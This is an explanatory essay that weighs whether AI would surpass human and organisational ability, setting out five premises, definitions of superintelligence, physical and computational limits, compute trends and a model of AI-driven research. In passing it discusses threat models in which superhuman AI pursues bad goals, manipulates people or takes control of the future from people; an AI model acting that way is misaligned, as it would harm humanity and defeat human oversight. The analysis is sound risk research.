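# Why AI would be expected to exceed human ability, and not merely share human technology

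## The argument and the premises it needs

Much of the disagreement about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether it will exceed human abilities and technology. On one view, AI is a new actor that will use the same tools and weapons as existing armies, companies and criminals, so the worst it could do is the worst that people could do with them. On the opposing view, AI will become more capable than people in all areas and will invent tools and weapons that nobody has today, which would remove that limit.

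The first view assumes "equal access", meaning that AI has the same technologies, weapons and information as people and is no better at using or extending them. If that is true, much of the talk about AI catastrophe is open to a simple objection. An AI with a stolen pathogen is no worse than a person with one, and the world has lived with that risk from people for decades. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, argues that the danger of engineered viruses is "hardly unique to AI" and that the same systems could help to develop vaccines. The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a similar position in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, where he doubts that AI could cause human extinction and puts the risk from AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war.

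The objection is serious because people built their present defences, from disease surveillance to safeguards on nuclear material, against human adversaries, so those defences already fit an AI with only human means. It also rightly requires anyone who expects worse from AI to name what it would have that a well-funded group of people lacks. "More intelligence" is not a sufficient answer, because weapons programmes already employ thousands of clever people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future), notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the arrival of John von Neumann, a famously quick mathematician, did not reduce the work to an afternoon. By this reasoning, we should not expect a mind somewhat smarter than one person to make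 better weapons than a hundred thousand people working together.

### Capability, power and "human level"

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of its goals or tools. Power is the ability to change the world as one chooses, and it depends on resources, tools, position and allies as well as capability. A brilliant chemist in a prison cell, for example, has hardly any power despite being very capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same distinction in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and they would drop the word "intelligence" because it conflates the two.

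"Human level" has no definite meaning until one says which human. The lowest of the usual standards is a typical person, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks. The next standard is an expert. An AI is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best people at it, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. Calling an AI "generally superhuman" is a much larger claim, because it means the AI is superhuman at nearly all the tasks that matter.

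At some tasks, a large organisation is harder for an AI to surpass than an expert is, and at others it is no harder. Grace gives an example from mathematics. If several people can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, then humanity as a whole cannot solve a ten either, so the first AI to do so slightly surpasses the best mathematician and, at the same moment, the whole species. Building an atomic bomb, however, takes an enormous quantity of ordinary competent work, so a large organisation can do far more of it than the best individual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, formalises the distinction. It defines an AI as "supercompetent" when it is more competent than every human in every productive domain, which is a comparison with individuals. An AI is "supercooperative" when a firm made up only of such AIs would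 raise its output per member without limit as it grew. These are separate conditions, and "superintelligent" has a third, which is that the AI must dominate every average profile of ability that a firm staffed only by people could reach.

The last standard is a person using AI, which changes as AI tools improve. Grace points out that an autonomous art-making system would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use it.

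Superintelligence is an AI that outperforms even large, well-coordinated groups of experts at nearly all tasks. In recent US federal documents, however, the word may refer to something as ordinary as a chatbot. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though it left legal definitions unchanged for now. The term was still causing confusion more than two months later, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

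Headroom is how far performance at a task can rise above the best human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because two careful players always draw and no machine can improve on that. Chess turned out to have a lot, and programs now play better than the world champions. Difficulty is a poor guide to headroom, because a task can also lack headroom if it is too hard for anyone. Grace gives the example of the weather, a chaotic system that an AI probably could not predict much further ahead than people do.

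Jagged capability means being far above people at some tasks and below them at others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) described the models of early 2026 this way, as strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but poor at storing long-term memories. A jagged system passes people in different abilities at different times. Since it would not be called AGI until most of its lagging abilities had caught up, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

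*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning human ability as the yardstick and instead measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, including useful ones that no human can do. It warns that a fixation on human level may misdirect the field. This may well be good advice for designers, but the comparison with people is unavoidable here because the objection from equal access claims that AI can do no more than people can.

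### The five premises

To overturn that claim, an argument has to get from facts about machines to a fact about harm. It takes five premises.

1. Possibility: machines more capable than people can exist.
2. Reach: the development of AI will not stop at human level.
3. Breadth: the superiority will cover the abilities that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
4. Power: greater ability yields means that people lack.
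5. Gap: people with AI tools, behind the defences they already have, will not keep up.

If all five premises are true, the harm that AI could do is not limited to what today's technology makes possible. The argument does not establish how likely a disaster is or when one would happen.

People sometimes express the conclusion by calling the possible harm "unbounded", meaning only that today's technology does not limit it. Physics, the supply of energy and materials, and the time that experiments take still would. Those who expect the most from AI tend to accept this. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the case for worrying about AI, describes a future system that would hugely outperform people in science and military strategy but would not be "infinitely intelligent, or capable of solving any problem". Genewein and colleagues call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent"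 and decline to promise that it could cure ageing.

To see how much the argument depends on each premise, suppose the best team of human hackers, given a year, would find ten ways into the control software of a country's electricity grid. According to the argument, an AI would find a hundred.

If any one of the five premises fails, the damage stays within what human attackers could have done. Without Possibility, no machine ever finds more than the ten flaws. Without Reach, such a machine could exist, but nobody builds it because progress levels off at the skill of the best team. The grid then faces the same ten ways in, found sooner and more cheaply. Without Breadth, the AI reads code better than anyone alive but is hopeless at everything else an attack requires, such as planning the operation or guessing how the grid's engineers will react. Without Power, the extra skill makes the attack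 no worse. The software may only ever have had ten flaws, or the other ninety may give no access beyond what the ten already give. Without Gap, the operators run an equally good AI first and fix all hundred flaws before anyone can use them.

Arguments of this form are weaker than they seem. Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion only about 33 per cent likely, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. But using the grid as the example makes the objection look stronger than it is, because the grid is only one target. The conclusion needs Power and Gap to hold for just one serious means of harm, and a defender who has fixed every vulnerability in the grid may still have no defence against a new pathogen.

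Critics doubt some of the premises more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, which concedes Possibility and most of Reach. They mainly dispute Breadth and Gap, because they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where a machine can far outperform people, and they expect people with AI to keep up with AI. Grace focuses more on Power. A failure of the argument would not show that AI is safe, since Holden Karnofsky, among others, holds that merely human-level AI would be dangerous enough in large numbers.

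The five premises concern what an AI could do, not what it would want. Grace divides the usual case for existential risk into three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, those goals are likely to be bad, and the systems would be able to take control of the future from people. Only the third claim is about capability, and the five premises are part of the argument for it. They would matter just as much if every AI did exactly as its owner asked, because the owner could ask for something terrible. Proving all five would not show whether any AI would try to do harm.

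### From Turing to a stricter definition

Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that machines, once they had begun to think, would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good gave an argument for this in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The process is now called recursive self-improvement. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, calls Good's reasoning the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

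Good's definition supposes a machine that already beats everyone at everything intellectual, so it assumes Possibility and Breadth. The reasoning then supports Reach, but Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Each machine might improve on the last by less and less, and Grace notes that feedback loops can run at very different speeds. The reasoning hardly involves Power and does not involve Gap. Good did not intend the paper as a warning, and opens it by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

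Good and Nick Bostrom both used the cleverest individual as their standard. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "virtually all domains of interest", and AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses the "virtually all" because a chess program would otherwise qualify. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but he does not consider them intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example.

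That exclusion matters because companies pursue goals, seek power and far exceed any individual's abilities, yet Grace observes that people keep the resulting problems more or less under control. If exceeding individuals were enough to remove the limit on harm, companies should have removed it long ago. The argument therefore needs a definition that requires AI to exceed organisations as well.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. In the comparison, the human group can rely on its best single member or a team of the ideal size, so the AI gains no advantage from the inefficiency of large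 groups.

They also address the problem that the standard of human ability rises as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. The comparison therefore limits people to the technology of 2010. The AI has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

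This test is far stricter than Good's or Bostrom's, and an AI that passed it would answer Grace's arithmetic about the hundred thousand weapon-makers, or come close. But passing it would not establish Gap, because the experts in the test have no modern AI, while the people who would have to defend themselves do. Genewein and colleagues considered a more relevant definition, under which an AI counts as superintelligent once a large group of people working with it does no better than the AI alone. They set it aside, partly because it is stricter, perhaps much stricter. Even if an AI met that definition, the defenders could keep up if they had an equally good AI working for them.

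## Whether human ability is a limit on what machines can do

Possibility is the weakest of the five premises, because it can be true even if no one ever builds a machine more capable than people. The usual argument for it starts from the human brain, so it does not depend on facts about current AI.

### The brain as an existence proof

The brain is a physical object, so at least one arrangement of ordinary matter is as intelligent as a person. Evolution produced that arrangement under constraints that have little to do with thinking well. Food was scarce, a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal, nerve cells signal slowly, and parents could support a child for only so many years. Engineers face none of these constraints. Unless the brain is at the limit of what physics allows, some other arrangement of matter would be more intelligent.

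Brains and computers differ greatly in power use, speed and size. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip can draw several hundred and a data centre can hold many thousands of chips. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) compares their speed and size. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at up to a few hundred metres a second, while light travels at 300 million, about a million times faster. The skull limits the size of a brain, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

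These ratios show only that the brain's hardware is slow and small compared with what engineers can already build. They do not mean that a machine thinks ten million times faster than a person. One cycle of a chip does a small piece of arithmetic, and a large language model needs billions of these operations to produce a single word, while the brain's tens of billions of neurons all work at once.

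AI Impacts also points out some gaps in the argument. No individual brain can do every job as well as the best person at it, so a single brain does not prove that a single machine could. A brain may have room for only one career's worth of knowledge, and a machine that could do every career would then need far more storage and might cost more. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example. People already do some tasks, such as choosing lunch from a menu, about as well as anything could, and AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of how many tasks leave room for improvement.

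The existence of a thing does not prove that anyone can make it. No engineer will ever reproduce the exact configuration of the water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago, for example. AI Impacts thinks intelligence is different, probably because engineers can use any system that does the tasks, rather than having to reproduce one exact configuration.

### From equivalence to extension

Chalmers argues in three steps that AI will exceed human ability. The first, equivalence, is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second, extension, is that AI will then surpass the most intelligent person. The third, amplification, is that it will go on to surpass people by as much as the most intelligent person surpasses a mouse. The argument assumes that no event or decision, such as a nuclear war or a ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

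There are two arguments that machines can match human intelligence. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computer could emulate human thought, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence entirely by behaviour, which is the right definition for questions about harm, because a system that designs weapons as well as a brilliant engineer is just as dangerous even if it understands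 nothing.

Whether human-level AI can be extended beyond human ability depends on how people first make it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Having children is a method of making human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate simulation only matches the original brain more closely. Machine learning, however, is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. All of today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this step of the argument looks stronger now than when Chalmers published it in 2010. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players, so machine learning does not always stop at human level.

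Someone who accepts equivalence can still reject extension if they think that nothing can be more intelligent than people, or that people can create intelligence equal to their own but no greater. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible but does not rule them out. Either limit would be a strange coincidence, given how many of the brain's constraints come from childbirth and food.

Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers describes how this might fail. If a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the whole infinite series would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent. Machines would still exceed human ability if the series began at the level of the best person.

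### What digital minds gain from computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. Some make an individual system better at its work, while others only provide more of the same system.

Larger memory and faster input make a single system more capable. Language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Suppose a legal case depends on a contradiction between two of ten thousand documents. Ten lawyers who each read a thousand could easily miss it because none of them has read both documents, and hiring more lawyers would not help much. A system that holds all ten thousand in its working memory could find it.

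Chalmers does not count thinking speed alone as intelligence, because a faster system with the same thoughts only reaches the same answer sooner. But under a deadline, a faster system can consider more options, so its answer may be better. How much better depends on the task. Genewein and colleagues warn that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even in chess, where programs improved by searching more cleverly.

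Lossless copying produces more systems of the same ability, so each of a thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician would still be mediocre. However, Genewein and colleagues think that a large, well-organised group of copies might be far more capable than any one of them. Moving a system to another computer improves it only if the new computer is better, but being able to move means that the system need not age or die with its hardware.

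Running more copies of an AI can make each copy more skilled, because the copies can share what they learn. A surgeon passes on skill slowly, through talk and practice, but copies of the same AI can share it directly, for example by averaging the changes that learning has made to their internal numbers. If a thousand copies each spent a week in a different hospital, every copy might end up with something like a thousand weeks of experience, though probably less, because studying a record of someone else's decisions does not always teach what making them would.

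Digital minds also have disadvantages. Analogue hardware like the brain could in principle use less energy. N. Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and put out so little information, and that machines without this bottleneck may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI some of these abstractions, but whether it gives enough is unclear.

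### A theoretical upper bound

A list of advantages does not show how far above people a machine could get. To ask that precisely, one needs a measure of intelligence that applies to any system. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

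Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that gives rewards totaling at most 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across E, each multiplied by 2 to the power of minus K. Simpler environments therefore count for much more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

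The measure rewards generality. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. A basic program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so people might score lower than some learning algorithms.

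The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, with each environment weighted as in the formula. As observations arrive, it lowers the probability of environments that fit them badly. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest score because the score is an average over these same environments and weights, and AIXI by definition maximises that average.

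But nobody can build AIXI. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Even if K, the length of the shortest program, were known, the calculations would be far too large to carry out.

We can therefore learn little from the bound about machines that people could build. People and thermostats both fall short of AIXI, and the theory does not give the distance for either. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing a table of what AIXI would do for a long enough time, but someone would first have to fill in the table. According to Genewein and colleagues, other algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force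 versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

The scale is also less objective than it looks. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the reference machine that runs it. Leike and Hutter show that the wrong choice of machine can reverse the ranking. They construct one that gives a very high weight to a world in which any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI that starts with this bias keeps to the policy as long as it yields some reward, and so never discovers that the punishment doesn't exist. If the policy predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI does the same, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. With another reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence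 Measure*, concede that the measure is "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly".

So the theory gives only weak support to Possibility. It shows that "more capable than people in general" can have a precise meaning, and it does not imply that human ability is the maximum.

### Physical and logical limits

Any real machine has limits that AIXI does not. Genewein and colleagues name several but give no figures. A rough calculation shows how far the brain is from the limit on energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between neurons. If each carried 300 signals a second, far more than they really do, the total would be 3 × 10¹⁶, about two hundred thousand times smaller than the number of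 erasures. A signal is not the same as an erased bit, so the comparison is crude, but it does not suggest that the brain has reached the limit of what physics allows.

Making a machine larger also increases the delay between its parts. Light takes about a third of a microsecond to cross a warehouse 100 metres long, and in that time a two-gigahertz chip completes more than 600 cycles. A very large machine would therefore spend much of its time waiting for signals from its distant parts, unless it could divide its work into pieces that rarely need to communicate.

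Some problems are so hard that extra computing power barely helps. If a scheduling problem consists of *n* yes-or-no choices and the only way to solve it is to check all 2ⁿ combinations, then a computer a thousand times faster can handle just ten more choices in the same time. Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods do much better in practice. Logic also imposes absolute limits, such as the fact that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. But there is no reason to think any of these limits coincide with human ability.

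### Chaos and the limits of foresight

People may already be close to the limit of how well chaotic systems such as the weather can be predicted. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better measurements extend a forecast only logarithmically, so each additional day requires multiplying the precision of the data by the same factor again.

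Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast a small error grows when a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius of 2 centimetres and are 5 centimetres apart. Two balls that start on almost the same path hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, so they move apart on the way to the next one. With these dimensions, the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so an initial error grows by a factor of at least 5ᴺ after *N* bounces.

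Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to 1.25 centimetres after three bounces and to more than 6 after four, which is larger than a disk, so the prediction is good for three bounces. A camera a thousand times more precise makes it good for seven. Another thousandfold improvement reduces the initial error to the width of an atom and makes the prediction good for eleven bounces, because on the twelfth the error reaches 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely therefore extends the prediction by eight bounces. Heninger adds that quantum uncertainty rules out going much further, however intelligent the predictor is.

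The calculation is correct, but Heninger goes too far in claiming that one cannot plan a consistently successful strategy without prediction. Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong objected that controlling a system is different from forecasting it. A pinball player with quick enough reactions doesn't need to know where the ball will be twelve bounces later. Heninger acknowledges that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up predictable ramps, and one comment quotes the writer Gwern as saying that they can go for days without losing a ball. The plasma in a fusion reactor is also chaotic, and operators contain it with fast automatic corrections, without any long-range forecast.

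Chaos limits some kinds of power. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic, as Heninger and Johnson suspect, then even a superintelligence could not manipulate someone with a plan that depended on predicting what that person would say next month. It would have to watch and adjust, as human manipulators do. A cyberattack on a power grid would not need such predictions, because software is designed to behave predictably.

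Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make brains much harder to simulate, which would weaken Chalmers's first argument for equivalence. If single neurons amplify tiny disturbances, a simulation might have to track individual proteins or even atoms. A reply on LessWrong argues that this would not be an obstacle to AGI, because intelligence cannot depend on the exact details of chaotic noise, so a random number generator could replace the noise. The reply seems right about intelligence in general, but a copy of a particular person's brain might soon behave differently from the original.

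### Experiments that run in real time

Cells grow at the same pace however fast a machine thinks. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Kelly argues that no amount of reading would reveal how the body ages, because the necessary data do not exist yet and the experiments take months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check in real time that the omission did not matter.

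This is a serious limit on speed. A LessWrong comment on the pinball essay mentions that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. An AI that cut the design time to one second would save only two days. But the limit applies to people too, and a more capable scientist learns more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better. Kelly agrees that AI will significantly accelerate discovery and objects only to the idea that it would do so instantly.

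### Whether mathematics can model intelligence

All of this assumes that engineers can build a general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that they never will. They are strict materialists, and their argument is about what mathematics can model. A computer can only run models, and machine learning obtains its models by fitting them to past data. Such a model is guaranteed to work on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Human beings and their surroundings keep changing in ways that the past does not represent, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no training data will ever be adequate.

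Such a process is called "non-ergodic", meaning that what happens over time in a single case differs from the average over all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate it with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. One win and one loss turn £100 into £90, so almost every player loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run. But wealth averaged over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, so someone who knew only the average would advise everyone to play.

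They also answer the existence argument. A perfect simulation of a brain would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure, and it would reproduce only one brain's history. This is a fair objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but an AI does not have to copy a brain to do what a brain does.

The main weakness of Landgrebe and Smith's case is that brains also have to learn from the past. A child sees a limited sample of the world and learns to handle situations that were not in it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation". So a physical system can do it, and evolution produced that system without any mathematical model of how it works. They would need to show that no process people set up, including training, could do the same, but they show only that success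 is not guaranteed.

Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's optimality does not assume that environments are ergodic. An agent can therefore in principle learn in a world that never repeats itself, provided that a computer could simulate that world. This does not show that anyone can build such an agent, because AIXI is incomputable and fails badly with the wrong starting assumptions.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will not be able to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. In its broad form, this prediction is already false. Genewein and colleagues mention two AI proofs, one about the equations of fluid flow and one of a conjecture about quantum computers. Neither proof existed before, so the models could not have found them in their training data. A defender could reply that mathematics is the kind of orderly system that computers can model, and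 that the real test is a negotiation or a war. This version is more plausible, but it is a doubt about Breadth, and machines could still far exceed people in science and engineering if it were correct.

Landgrebe and Smith are more careful when they criticise AI tests. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming test, which found that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws and that models had memorised some of the solutions. Memorisation makes models look better than they are, but some of the flaws made them look worse, because the test rejected correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say it would be a mistake to treat such failures as proof that general machine intelligence is impossible.

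### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kelly's main objection is that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not one quantity. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla on a single line. Kelly expects AIs to be many kinds of alien minds, each better than people in some ways and worse in others.

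Kelly is probably right about the scale, and the Legg-Hutter measure, which depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, is some evidence for this. But the argument about AI doesn't need a scale, because one can compare machines with people a task at a time without adding the results together. Chalmers restates the case this way. It needs only one ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, and a second that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which improves along with the first. Whether the two improve together is a factual question, and Chalmers admits that the answer may vary, since wisdom, for example, might not keep up with calculation.

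Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialised one. This is true of two machines built with the same resources. But Possibility compares machines with people, and a general system could be worse at each task than a machine specialised for it and still be better than any person at all of them. More resources also let a designer improve several abilities at once, and machines can be larger and use more energy than the brain.

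A group of AI systems could also exceed human ability even if no single system did. AI Impacts counts AI as superhuman if a set of systems together matches people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpasses them at some. Kelly accepts that machines as a class already beat any individual at physical feats such as running and lifting, though no one machine can do everything an average person does. The same could happen with mental work. Someone with a thousand specialised AIs could use the best one for each part of a plan.

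## Whether AI progress would carry on past human level

Even if machines more capable than people are possible, developers might never build them. Progress could stall near the level of a good expert, or people could decide to stop there.

Companies have no commercial reason to stop at human level. A program that designs drugs slightly better than the best chemist is worth more than one that only equals the chemist, and in cyber-defence each side loses if its AI falls behind the other's. Some leaders of AI research would still like to go more slowly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which supports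 the aim and lists drawbacks of the proposed measure. Such limits would delay more capable AI, perhaps for a long time, but would not hold it at human level permanently.

The training methods have no built-in stopping point at human level. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its "loss", a measure of its prediction error, can keep falling after the model predicts better than any person would. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. A program that checks mathematical proofs gives the same reward whether or not a mathematician could have found the proof. Ability might still level off, but a stall at exactly human level would need a special cause, such as a shortage of data or of people able to grade the work. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems.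 They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing to determine how far AI gets.

### How fast the inputs grow

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If engineers learn to train the same model with a third of the computation, they gain as much as if they had tripled their chips.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective computation from the trends of roughly the past decade. Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, a figure that comes partly from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computation it takes to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 because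 every factor is uncertain. By a more recent estimate, algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would raise the product to 22.5.

Ten years at this pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but spending cannot grow this fast for that long. At 2.5 times a year, it would rise about 9,500-fold in a decade, turning a budget of $100 billion into about $950 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. If spending stayed flat and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year, or about 3.4 million-fold in ten years, mostly because of better algorithms.

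Algorithms may already matter more than hardware. Kaplan wrote that they have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased models, and the results for the newest, from November, show no sign of a plateau. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article by 机器之心, reports that this model has a much lower loss and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

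Tenfold growth in effective compute may produce less than tenfold growth in ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think both are possible, as is anything in between.

It is hard to say even whether AI progress so far has been steady or exponential, because no measure of AI ability has equal units. *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts such measures with temperature, where every degree is the same size. For example, a chess program that gains 400 rating points every decade improves in a straight line on the rating scale. But every 400 points multiply its odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so measured by those odds, it improves exponentially.

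Cheaper computing would matter even if ability stopped rising. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. An AI equal to one good expert could then run in numbers that no human organisation could match.

### A model of AI that improves AI

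All these trends come from a period in which people did most of the research. To see what might change if AI did it, economists' models of research are useful. A common one is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of software halves the growth rate from the same effort.

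While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Software growth then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *R*, the rate at which extra effort just makes up for extra difficulty. The model predicts steady exponential progress in this period whatever the two exponents are, so smooth past trends are not evidence about what happens after automation.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

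$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c'A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c′* is another constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, because each improvement adds more to research than it adds to the difficulty of the next one. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. Every doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ − β, so each doubling takes 2 to the power β − λ times as long as the one before.

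With λ at 1 and β at 0.7, that factor is about 0.81. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take 4.7 years. With β at 1.3, the factor is about 1.23. The three doublings after the first would take 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months, and all ten would take about 30 years.

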